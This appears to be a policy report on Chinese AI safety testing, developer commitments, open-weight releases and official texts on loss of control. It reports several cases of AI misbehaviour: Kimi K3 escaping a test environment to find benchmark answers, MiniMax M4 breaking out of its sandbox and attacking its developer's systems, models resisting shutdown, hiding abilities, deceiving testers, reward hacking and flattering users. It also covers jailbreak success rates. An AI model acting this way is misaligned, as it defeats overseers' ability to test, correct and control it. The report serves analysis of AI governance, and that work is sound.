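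Each model gets a capability score for how well it performs dangerous tasks and a safety score for how well its safeguards work. The risk index combines the two and is highest for capable models with weak safeguards. In a simplified version, which may differ from Concordia AI's own calculation, the index is the capability score multiplied by the percentage of full safety that the model lacks. A model with 60 points for capability and 80 for safety has an index of 60 × 0.20 = 12. A successor with 80 points for capability and the same safety score has an index of 80 × 0.20 = 16, which is a third higher.

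The published figures for cyberattacks fit this pattern:

| Measure | A year earlier | 2025 report | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score for knowledge of cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 | 28% |
| Best score for exploiting weaknesses | 55.4 | 91.7 | 66% |
| Best score for capture-the-flag | 25.0 | 40.0 | 60% |
| Highest risk index for cyberattacks | – | – | 31% |

Under the simplified formula, a 31 per cent increase in capability would raise the index by 31 per cent if safety stayed the same. Hacking skill grew enough to explain the whole increase in the index, even if no developer had weakened its safeguards.

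The highest index also rose by 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures describe the riskiest model so far, so they can never fall, and one careless developer can push them up while everyone else improves. The results for individual model families are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low index in every area. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, the index for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year and then fell. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did the biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan.

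The gap between models' skill and their safeguards was widest in biology. Four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But on one set of harmful biological questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent of the time.

Concordia AI assesses the risk of loss of control partly through an honesty test, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Yao's warning about deceptive models also applies to this test.

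On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. A likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests, reward the model for refusing them and count the refusals. It is much harder to list all the situations in which a model might mislead its supervisors, or to be sure that a model isn't behaving well only because it is being tested.

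On 12 August Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold and that its risk indices had risen severalfold, much more than the increases of 17 to 50 per cent a year earlier. The index has no fixed relation to the chance of harm, so the rise does not mean that a catastrophe had become several times as likely. Concordia AI had launched the second version of the platform on 19 July, and changes in its methods may explain part of the rise.

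### Could anyone measure the AI-45° Law?

The laboratory says its evaluations are guided by Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, in which safety and capability rise together along a diagonal line. Yang and colleagues, who include Zhou, call the present state of the field "crippled AI" because safety lags so far behind capability. They allow some deviation from the line within a defined range and do not require "strict adherence."

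The angle of a line plotting safety against capability depends on the units. Suppose a new model scores 70 for capability where its predecessor scored 50, and refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests instead of 80. Capability has risen by 20 points and safety by only 10, so the company has broken the AI-45° Law. But if the company counts failures instead, safety appears to have improved much more than capability, because the new model answers 10 per cent of harmful requests instead of 20, which makes it twice as safe by that measure, while its capability has risen by only 40 per cent.

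Test scores also have a ceiling, because a model can refuse at most all of the harmful requests, while its abilities can keep growing. The safety it needs may not grow in proportion to its abilities either. A model that has learned to deceive its testers needs new kinds of safeguards that a higher refusal rate would not provide.

The law is still useful for catching clear failures. If capability rises and safety does not rise at all, no choice of units will put the model on the diagonal. Concordia AI's first report found almost exactly this in reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but about as safe. The safety stagnation it reported in May 2026 is another case if capability was still rising. Regulators could use the law to show that a developer has neglected safety, but not to certify that it has done enough.

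Yellow lines avoid the problem because each one concerns a single danger. A tester only has to decide whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, without comparing that ability with the model's honesty in a common unit. The lines are therefore more useful in practice than the law that inspired them.

### The Beijing institute, CAICT and Peking University

Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has built its own set of tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Zeng co-wrote, presents it as a framework for evaluating frontier risks. According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), Meta's Llama-4-Maverick almost never gave harmful help when testers asked for it directly, but did so about 30 per cent of the time when they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's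 safeguards. The researchers call this superficial safety "soft defense".

No model passed every test. Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks, but they often failed the tests in which they acted as autonomous agents, and they almost always flattered users.

Concordia AI's findings on jailbreaks also agree. It tried 31 methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reports that the Center for AI Safety has its own index, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk. The Chinese groups gave some of their best scores to models from Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to keep advanced chips out of China, so they do not seem to be promoting Chinese models, though their work might be biased in other ways.

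In July 2025 CAICT released results from tests of how safely 15 models write code. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI had earlier concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed to testing little more than hallucinations, but withdrew that conclusion after finding the coding results. There is still no sign that CAICT has repeated its 2024 tests for "appeal for power".

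CAICT keeps most of its detailed results anonymous. For example, it reported that attacks had increased the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model by 200 per cent, but did not name the model, so customers who want to avoid it cannot identify it. In the 2026 round, CAICT tests models in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results. Companies have good reason to advertise a certificate, so buyers will probably hear more about the models that did well.

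CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The figure may combine political topics with dangerous ones, which separate scores would avoid.

University groups tend to look for individual flaws. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, or just random characters, could make DeepSeek-R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could use this flaw to exhaust a company's computing power with very little effort, though it wouldn't cause anyone to lose control of a model.

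### After a bad result

None of these groups can make developers act on its findings. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI have no power over companies, and registration for CAICT's tests is voluntary. The law does little to compel companies either. ChinAI, citing an interview with Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, reports that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting to the government in time.

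A company can also treat uncertain results as permission to proceed. The Shanghai testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said they needed more detailed work to reach a firmer conclusion. Under the safety case that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice, such doubt would count against the developer, but no Chinese developer currently has to make such a case.

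The frameworks that Western companies wrote for themselves have not proved much firmer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company that ignored a yellow line could therefore point to American examples.

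Tests can still influence companies that want customers or a good reputation. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best example so far. According to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited the danger of misuse and first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

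## What Chinese AI companies have promised and done

Z.ai had promised more than most Chinese developers before it held back GLM-5.3. In May 2024 the company, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese one among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. The AIIA's commitments followed in December 2024, with 17 signatories.

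### The two sets of commitments compared

The AIIA text "closely mirrors" the Seoul one, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article on CnAISDA. The clauses on testing and organisation do match closely, but the two texts differ on what a company should do after a bad result.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Red-team every model before release or update |
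| Thresholds | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| After a bad result | Do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No promise to hold the model back |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Be open about safety measures and about what models can and cannot do |
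| Organisation | Assign responsibility and resources within the company | Set up a safety team or similar body |

Unlike the AIIA signatories, the Seoul signatories promised not to build a system whose risks they could not contain, which is on paper the strongest kind of norm. But they choose their own thresholds, and until a company publishes one, nobody can tell whether it has broken its promise. The publication clause is therefore the most important one for outsiders, and the easiest to check. In 2025, after the deadline had passed, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

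In July 2025 CnAISDA reissued the AIIA commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign this second round, though it may still have been testing its models.

### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba

In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks but had not published the results. Private tests can help a company avoid an accident, but they do little to reassure competitors, who cannot see what the company looked for or what it did about the findings.

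DeepSeek has since become more open. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on DeepSeek's methods against *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how developers score its work instead of doing the task. Around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy for managing "systemic risk" on its website. The policy sets out how the company will assess and reduce risks from its models, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones, according to the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

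This goes further than signing the AIIA commitments, because setting a requirement for release implies that some models will fail it. If DeepSeek ever withholds a release on these grounds, it will have reached the fourth strength. For now it has only made a promise, which it can rewrite at any time, as several American companies have rewritten theirs.

Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The AIIA commitments ask for something similar. A department gives safety staff a budget and a manager to report to, but how much it matters depends on whether they can stop a product launch.

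Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its models private. Heads of Chinese laboratories described this as a business decision when they spoke to foreign visitors at the World AI Conference in July, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), so it may not reflect caution about open release. A closed model is easier to monitor and withdraw whatever the reason for closing it, but a company that closes a model to earn more from it may open it again when the market changes.

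Graylin and colleagues also found that developers generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and are largely unconcerned about loss of control. Several people at the conference blamed American chip controls, arguing that laboratories short of computing power have less available for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They are probably partly right, since thorough tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power. But the argument also suits companies that want more chips, and those companies could use any extra chips to train larger models instead.

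These impressions come from private conversations in July. In the following months, three companies changed how they released powerful models because of the models' hacking abilities.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and the training worked better than the company had planned. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, against 24.4 per cent for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the higher score to the model pursuing whatever rewards it could earn for exploiting flaws, though the company had mainly wanted it to find them. Two American models scored 78.0 and 76.5 per cent on the same test.

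On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Paying subscribers could also use the model through Z.ai's own services before the weights came out. That is consistent with the purpose of the delay, because a company can monitor its subscribers' use and cut off their access.

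The plan resembles the procedure that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in London four months earlier, which was to test a dangerous model, delay its release, and let defenders use it first. But the scientists wanted the length of the delay to depend on the risks, whereas Z.ai announced a period of about two weeks at the outset. They also wanted developers of the most dangerous models to keep checking who their users are, as OpenAI and Anthropic do by requiring organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai could no longer do this once it published the weights, and it acknowledged at the time that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

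Two weeks is also a short time to fix software. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and then the owners of the affected machines have to install it, which often takes hospitals and small companies months.

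Even so, the company made a real sacrifice. It withheld the weights of its best model for two weeks while competing with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for first place among open-weight models, and it drew attention to a danger it could have kept quiet about.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the practice tasks used in its reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. The previous model, Kimi K3, had attracted scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot said it did not want its open models to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

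To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on this in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
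| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. Of 100 flaws like those in the test, an attacker could expect to exploit about 33 with Kimi K3, 81 with the released model and 90 or 91 with the unfiltered one. The cuts look more effective when measured by the share of flaws the model cannot exploit, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker usually needs only one exploitable flaw.

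So much skill probably remained for two reasons. Programming well takes much of the same knowledge as hacking. Also, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could limit what the model learned in that later training but not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

Moonshot still published the weights by 4 November, the deadline it had announced at the launch on 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could now run the model independently. The twelve-day gap was not a safety delay like Z.ai's. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Moonshot had scheduled a similar gap of eleven days for Kimi K3, and there is no sign that a bad test result would have postponed either release.

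On the scale of five strengths, Moonshot clearly reached the first two by naming a risk and testing for it. Its stated aim works as a threshold, the third strength, but a loose one that rises with other companies' models. The aim is also ambiguous. If the "absolute frontier" means the best of all models, an open model only slightly weaker than the best closed one would be acceptable. If it means the best open model, Moonshot's filtering mattered, because by its own figures the unfiltered version would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. On either reading, DeepSeek's next release could raise the threshold enough for Moonshot to publish a model that is better at hacking.

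Moonshot also partly reached the fourth strength, because it trained a more dangerous version and withheld it. It did not reach the fifth, because that version exists and the company could still use it internally.

The method seems to have done little harm to the model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test for AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other companies can therefore copy the method without losing many customers, which is the best thing about it. For the same reason, Moonshot's use of it is little evidence of what the company would do if safety meant losing many customers.

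### MiniMax keeps some capabilities back

MiniMax went a little further with M4, which it had announced by early December 2026. It restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions. Ma reports that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness. In tests, it had also combined several flaws to escape its test environment, gain greater control over outside computers and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its defences.

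Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the restrictions will hold, because that depends on whether the public version never learned the skills or has them but learned to refuse certain requests.

| Case | What the company gave up | What it kept or did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Two weeks of open release | Trained the model to find flaws, then published the weights |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About a sixth of the gain in hacking skill | Published the weights of a model far better at hacking than its predecessor |
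| MiniMax, M4 | Some capabilities in the public version | Offers them to selected Chinese institutions |
| DeepSeek, December policy | Nothing so far | Promised stricter conditions for its most advanced models |

Three of these four companies withheld something because of a model's capabilities, a step the AIIA commitments do not include. They were responding to dangers they had measured in their own models and to AI systems breaking into real computers that summer. The AIIA text probably influenced them less. A norm also spreads more easily when companies can see competitors following it, and Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax compete for the same customers.

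### Outside grades

The best-known safety grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts marks companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the summer of 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F. In the next edition, that December, both rose to a D, and Alibaba Cloud was graded for the first time, receiving a D-minus. The highest grade any company received in either edition was a C-plus.

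Companies score higher on the index if they publish policies and answer questions, which is more customary in the United States than in China. The institute has acknowledged this and pointed out that Chinese companies rely less on their own rules because the state already regulates them. A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless or that it is secretive. By the summer 2026 edition, four American companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which also narrowed the difference in written promises between American and Chinese companies.

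Remler (2026) used different criteria in *Red Lines* and reached a much harsher verdict. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he assessed seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He asked how their systems could harm American security by strengthening China's armed forces and hackers, spreading censorship and propaganda, and making other countries dependent on Chinese technology. He concluded that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and cited a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

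That last finding is a defect that DeepSeek's engineers could fix. Many of Remler's other criteria concern the Communist Party's power over companies, which no safety team can change. A Chinese developer could adopt every measure the Future of Life Institute recommends and still count as a threat by his standards.

But Remler wants to measure what a system can do in absolute terms, and his reasoning applies to any grading. He argues that rankings make people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. An attack that uses a model to disable a hospital's computers is just as harmful if a better model exists.

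### The case for open weights

All seven companies compete in China, where open release has become the normal way to publish a leading model. The arguments for it are partly commercial. Users can adapt an open model, run it cheaply and keep their data on their own machines. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* considers these advantages more important for many purposes than a slightly better score. Few Chinese customers pay for text-based AI services, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, according to Graylin and colleagues. A foreign company that would hesitate to send its documents to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own server.

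Openness also serves the state. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out that openness puts Chinese technology into everyday use around the world and may earn some goodwill while American companies keep even their older models closed. The Wire China's *Can China keep its AI open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in July 2026 to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

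Chinese developers also defend open models on safety grounds. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. One incident supports their argument. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because leading American models, whose guardrails did not distinguish investigators from attackers, had declined to help.

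Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy asked in *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) how far open models are global public goods. Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot exclude anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Open weights fit that definition well, but critics worry because no one can be excluded from using them.

### A release that nobody can recall

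If an open model proves dangerous, its developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it, which criminals have no reason to do. The British AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes, but licences do not help much because hackers who are already breaking the law are unlikely to respect them.

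How serious this is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench. It never reached the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Defenders with early access to those models would therefore have had some time to prepare before open models caught up.

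That time is getting shorter. The British institute estimated it at six to ten months in early 2025 and later at four to seven months. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that month that open models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he has an interest in saying this, but the British institute, which sells no models, has a similar worry.

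*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graduated approach in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. Most Chinese developers instead publish unless they find a reason not to. Even Z.ai and Moonshot announced when they would release their weights before outsiders had examined the models. Under the graduated approach, Moonshot would have had to show that 81 per cent was safe enough, but it showed only that the figure was lower than 90.5 per cent.

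In 2026, both companies and officials showed signs of becoming more cautious. In July, analysts told the South China Morning Post that a change in regulation might be imminent because open Chinese models were catching up so quickly (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). That summer the commerce ministry reportedly held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on export controls, which Trivium China, a research firm, thought could change how companies release weights. But laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, and that DeepSeek intended to remain open. In October the government proposed export controls on some AI technologies, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

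Chinese AI companies will probably keep releasing models openly, but with more exceptions. They have found ways to publish a flagship model a little later or in a less dangerous form, and no major developer has yet announced that a model is too dangerous to release openly at all.

### Company leaders and self-improving AI

All the measures so far concern what outsiders can do with a model. Several Chinese company leaders have also warned about what AI systems might do on their own, while their companies are giving AI a larger role in developing AI.

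Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Within a year his engineers were using AI agents to help train GLM-5.3. The model learned by attempting tasks in simulated workspaces, and the company needed more of these than its staff could build:

1. AI agents built many of the workspaces and, for some tasks, also the reward signals that determine what counts as success.
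2. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable.
3. The grading agent then scored the model's attempts. Its verdict counted only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.
4. The model adjusted itself to earn higher scores.

AI systems wrote some of the exercises and graded the answers, which helped shape a more capable AI system. This is still some way from the self-improvement that the scientists in Beijing wanted to forbid, because people designed and approved the process and took part in it. But it shows how a company could move toward such self-improvement without ever deciding to allow it, by giving AI systems one more task each time its staff run short of time.

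Moonshot advertises a related skill. In one internal test, Kimi K3.1 Pro taught a simulated human body to walk, working through 167 assignments in which it analysed experiments, diagnosed failures and revised its approach. The task is harmless, but a system would need the same ability to plan and interpret experiments to improve its own training.

DeepSeek is working towards AGI, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the paper that warned about untrustworthy AI agents. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" rather than as a godlike intelligence. Human work includes AI engineering, so a company that reaches even this modest goal will have a system that can help build its successor. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, expects AI to match him within a year.

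Eric Xu of Huawei drew the opposite conclusion from uncertainty about the risks, suggesting that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they feel those risks. Thorbecke calls acceleration the wrong answer in both countries and notes that China already has nearly 1,000 large language models, whose developers are putting more and more resources into agents. Xu's approach is particularly weak for self-improving systems because, if each version helps build the next one faster, a company may have very little time between first noticing the danger and losing the ability to respond.

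Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data cuts would not help if self-improvement began inside the company. But the Seoul commitments cover development as well as deployment, so Z.ai and MiniMax have promised, in principle, to stop building a system if they cannot keep its risks within limits. To apply this promise to self-improvement, they would first have to define the limit.

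## How far scientists' warnings have reached Chinese policy

Chinese developers will have to stop at a dangerous threshold only if the state requires it, because a company can change its own promises when a competitor gets ahead. Scientists who want such thresholds therefore need to persuade officials. They cannot back an opposition party that promises stricter rules, but some of them can talk to the people in charge.

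### Routes to the leadership

Scientists can warn China's leaders most directly by briefing them in person. The Politburo holds study sessions on subjects it considers important, and Zheng Nanning briefed it at one in April 2025, only the second on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The party publishes only summaries, so outsiders do not know whether Zheng raised loss of control. His first known public warning about loss of control came three months later. The briefing is evidence that a worried scientist had access to the leaders, but not that he changed their minds.

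Advisers to the State Council such as Xue Lan have more regular contact with government. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. Chinese and Western scientists used the same description in Venice two months later.

Two groups of legal scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one centred on China University of Political Science and Law, have been drafting proposals for a national AI law. Concordia AI reported that both called in early 2026 for rules on extreme risks, including loss of control. At the annual meetings of China's legislature and top political advisory body that March, the chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin warned that AI could escape human control, a warning that also suited his company's business.

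Scientists can reach a wider official audience through the party's newspapers. People's Daily published its conversation with Zeng Yi about superintelligence in January 2026 and its interview with Xue Lan in July. Editors would be unlikely to print these warnings if the leadership had banned the subject, but printing them does not commit the government to anything.

The last two routes are committees that write technical standards and associations with state backing. Scientists have gone furthest along these.

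### A safety institute without staff

CnAISDA, the network that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, began as an idea among scientists. Britain and the United States announced institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject of such institutes, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about China having one.

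Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month, institutions in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the country's safety institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. The government brought the rivals together in this one network, which meant it did not have to choose between them.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is its main public spokesperson. AI Frontiers lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders. Tsinghua University provides its address and telephone number. The most surprising member is an industry ministry research centre that works mainly on industrial development. Singer and colleagues suggest the centre may be there to balance the members who care most about safety.

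CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, host discussions and advise the government, but it cannot order a company to do anything. In 2025 the network had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, later confirmed this. Nobody has explained publicly which part of the government it answers to.

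The network's founders seem to have adjusted their message to the audience. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks only for early warning of such systems, without thresholds. The English text is more demanding because a threshold would give a regulator a point at which to act.

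CnAISDA may also lose its role as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body based in Shanghai would take over that role. Governments signed the agreement to set up this body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), its purpose is to help developing countries catch up in AI. If it does replace CnAISDA, the scientists would lose a platform to an organisation with a different mission.

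### Loss of control in official texts

The Chinese government first put its name to a warning about advanced AI at Bletchley in November 2023. The declaration that it signed with the United States, the European Union and others refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It created no legal duties, and Chinese officials were agreeing to a text for a British summit. Since then, Chinese institutions have described the danger in their own words:

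| Text | What it says about loss of control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | Nobody |
| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Nobody |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Does not name it, but calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Officials |
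| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Developers, who must be able to intervene in and block an agent's improper behaviour |
| Xi Jinping's speech, July 2026 | Names the risk and says that AI must always remain under human control | Party and state officials |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Some models have already resisted shutdown or deceived testers | Nobody |
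| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival | Nobody |

The three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 publishes every September, show the clearest change. In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they could not rule out a struggle for control with some future AI, as Reuters reports. A year later they described how it might begin. They also proposed remedies, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). In the 2026 edition they cite cases from the industry in which existing models disabled a shutdown script or hid their abilities.

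The 2026 edition also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks and for prompt action against threats to human survival. But in the same principles, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority" and wants regulators to allow room for mistakes with new technologies. A developer can correct a mistake with a chatbot later, but the document does not explain how tolerance for mistakes applies to a system that people might be unable to stop.

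The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 carries much more weight than the frameworks because it influences budgets and officials' priorities. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) found that the plan has more on AI safety than the previous one, including a call to manage risks throughout a system's life. But the only concrete dangers it lists are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". The plan also calls for "exploring pathways" towards AGI, the technology that worries the scientists most.

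In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi put human control of AI among the leadership's stated aims. He told his audience to take seriously both "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and "derivative" risks, which come from its effects on society. In his next sentence, which Chen Zhimin quoted in People's Daily, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Foreign listeners probably heard this as a complaint about American chip controls. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches or mention it in a list, and called its prominence in this one a "subtle but meaningful posture shift".

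The strongest wording appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, in an article signed Qing Yuan. The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) AI could develop goals that do not match human expectations, which could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in a publication this authoritative. Some readers consider it the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some take *baofa* in the looser sense of "burst".

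The rest of the article supports the cautious reading. The warning is a single sentence that comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan recommends red lines but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and does not propose slowing down. The article suggests starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. On 27 November the journal's website published the recommendations separately, without the sentence about human survival.

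None of these texts obliges a developer to withhold a model because people might lose control of it. The agent guidelines come closest. They require developers to improve their ability to detect and block an agent's improper behaviour, and state that users should keep the final decision. A company can make those improvements without delaying a release. The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law creates no binding obligations for developers either, according to AI Safety in China. Official policy has firmly reached the first of the five strengths, naming the risk, but has only begun to move beyond it.

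### Did the scientists cause the change?

The timing is consistent with scientists having influenced the texts. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines against self-replication and power seeking by AI. Six months later, the first framework described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. The drafters may have taken the idea from this meeting or from foreign research that the scientists had also read. Officials concerned only with censorship are unlikely to have invented this scenario.

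Some wording also seems to have passed from experts to Xi. TC260's 2025 framework, which experts from laboratories, universities and companies helped to write, included "preventing loss of control" as a principle. Xi's first known use of the term for AI specifically came ten months later, though he had used it in January 2026 for future technologies in general.

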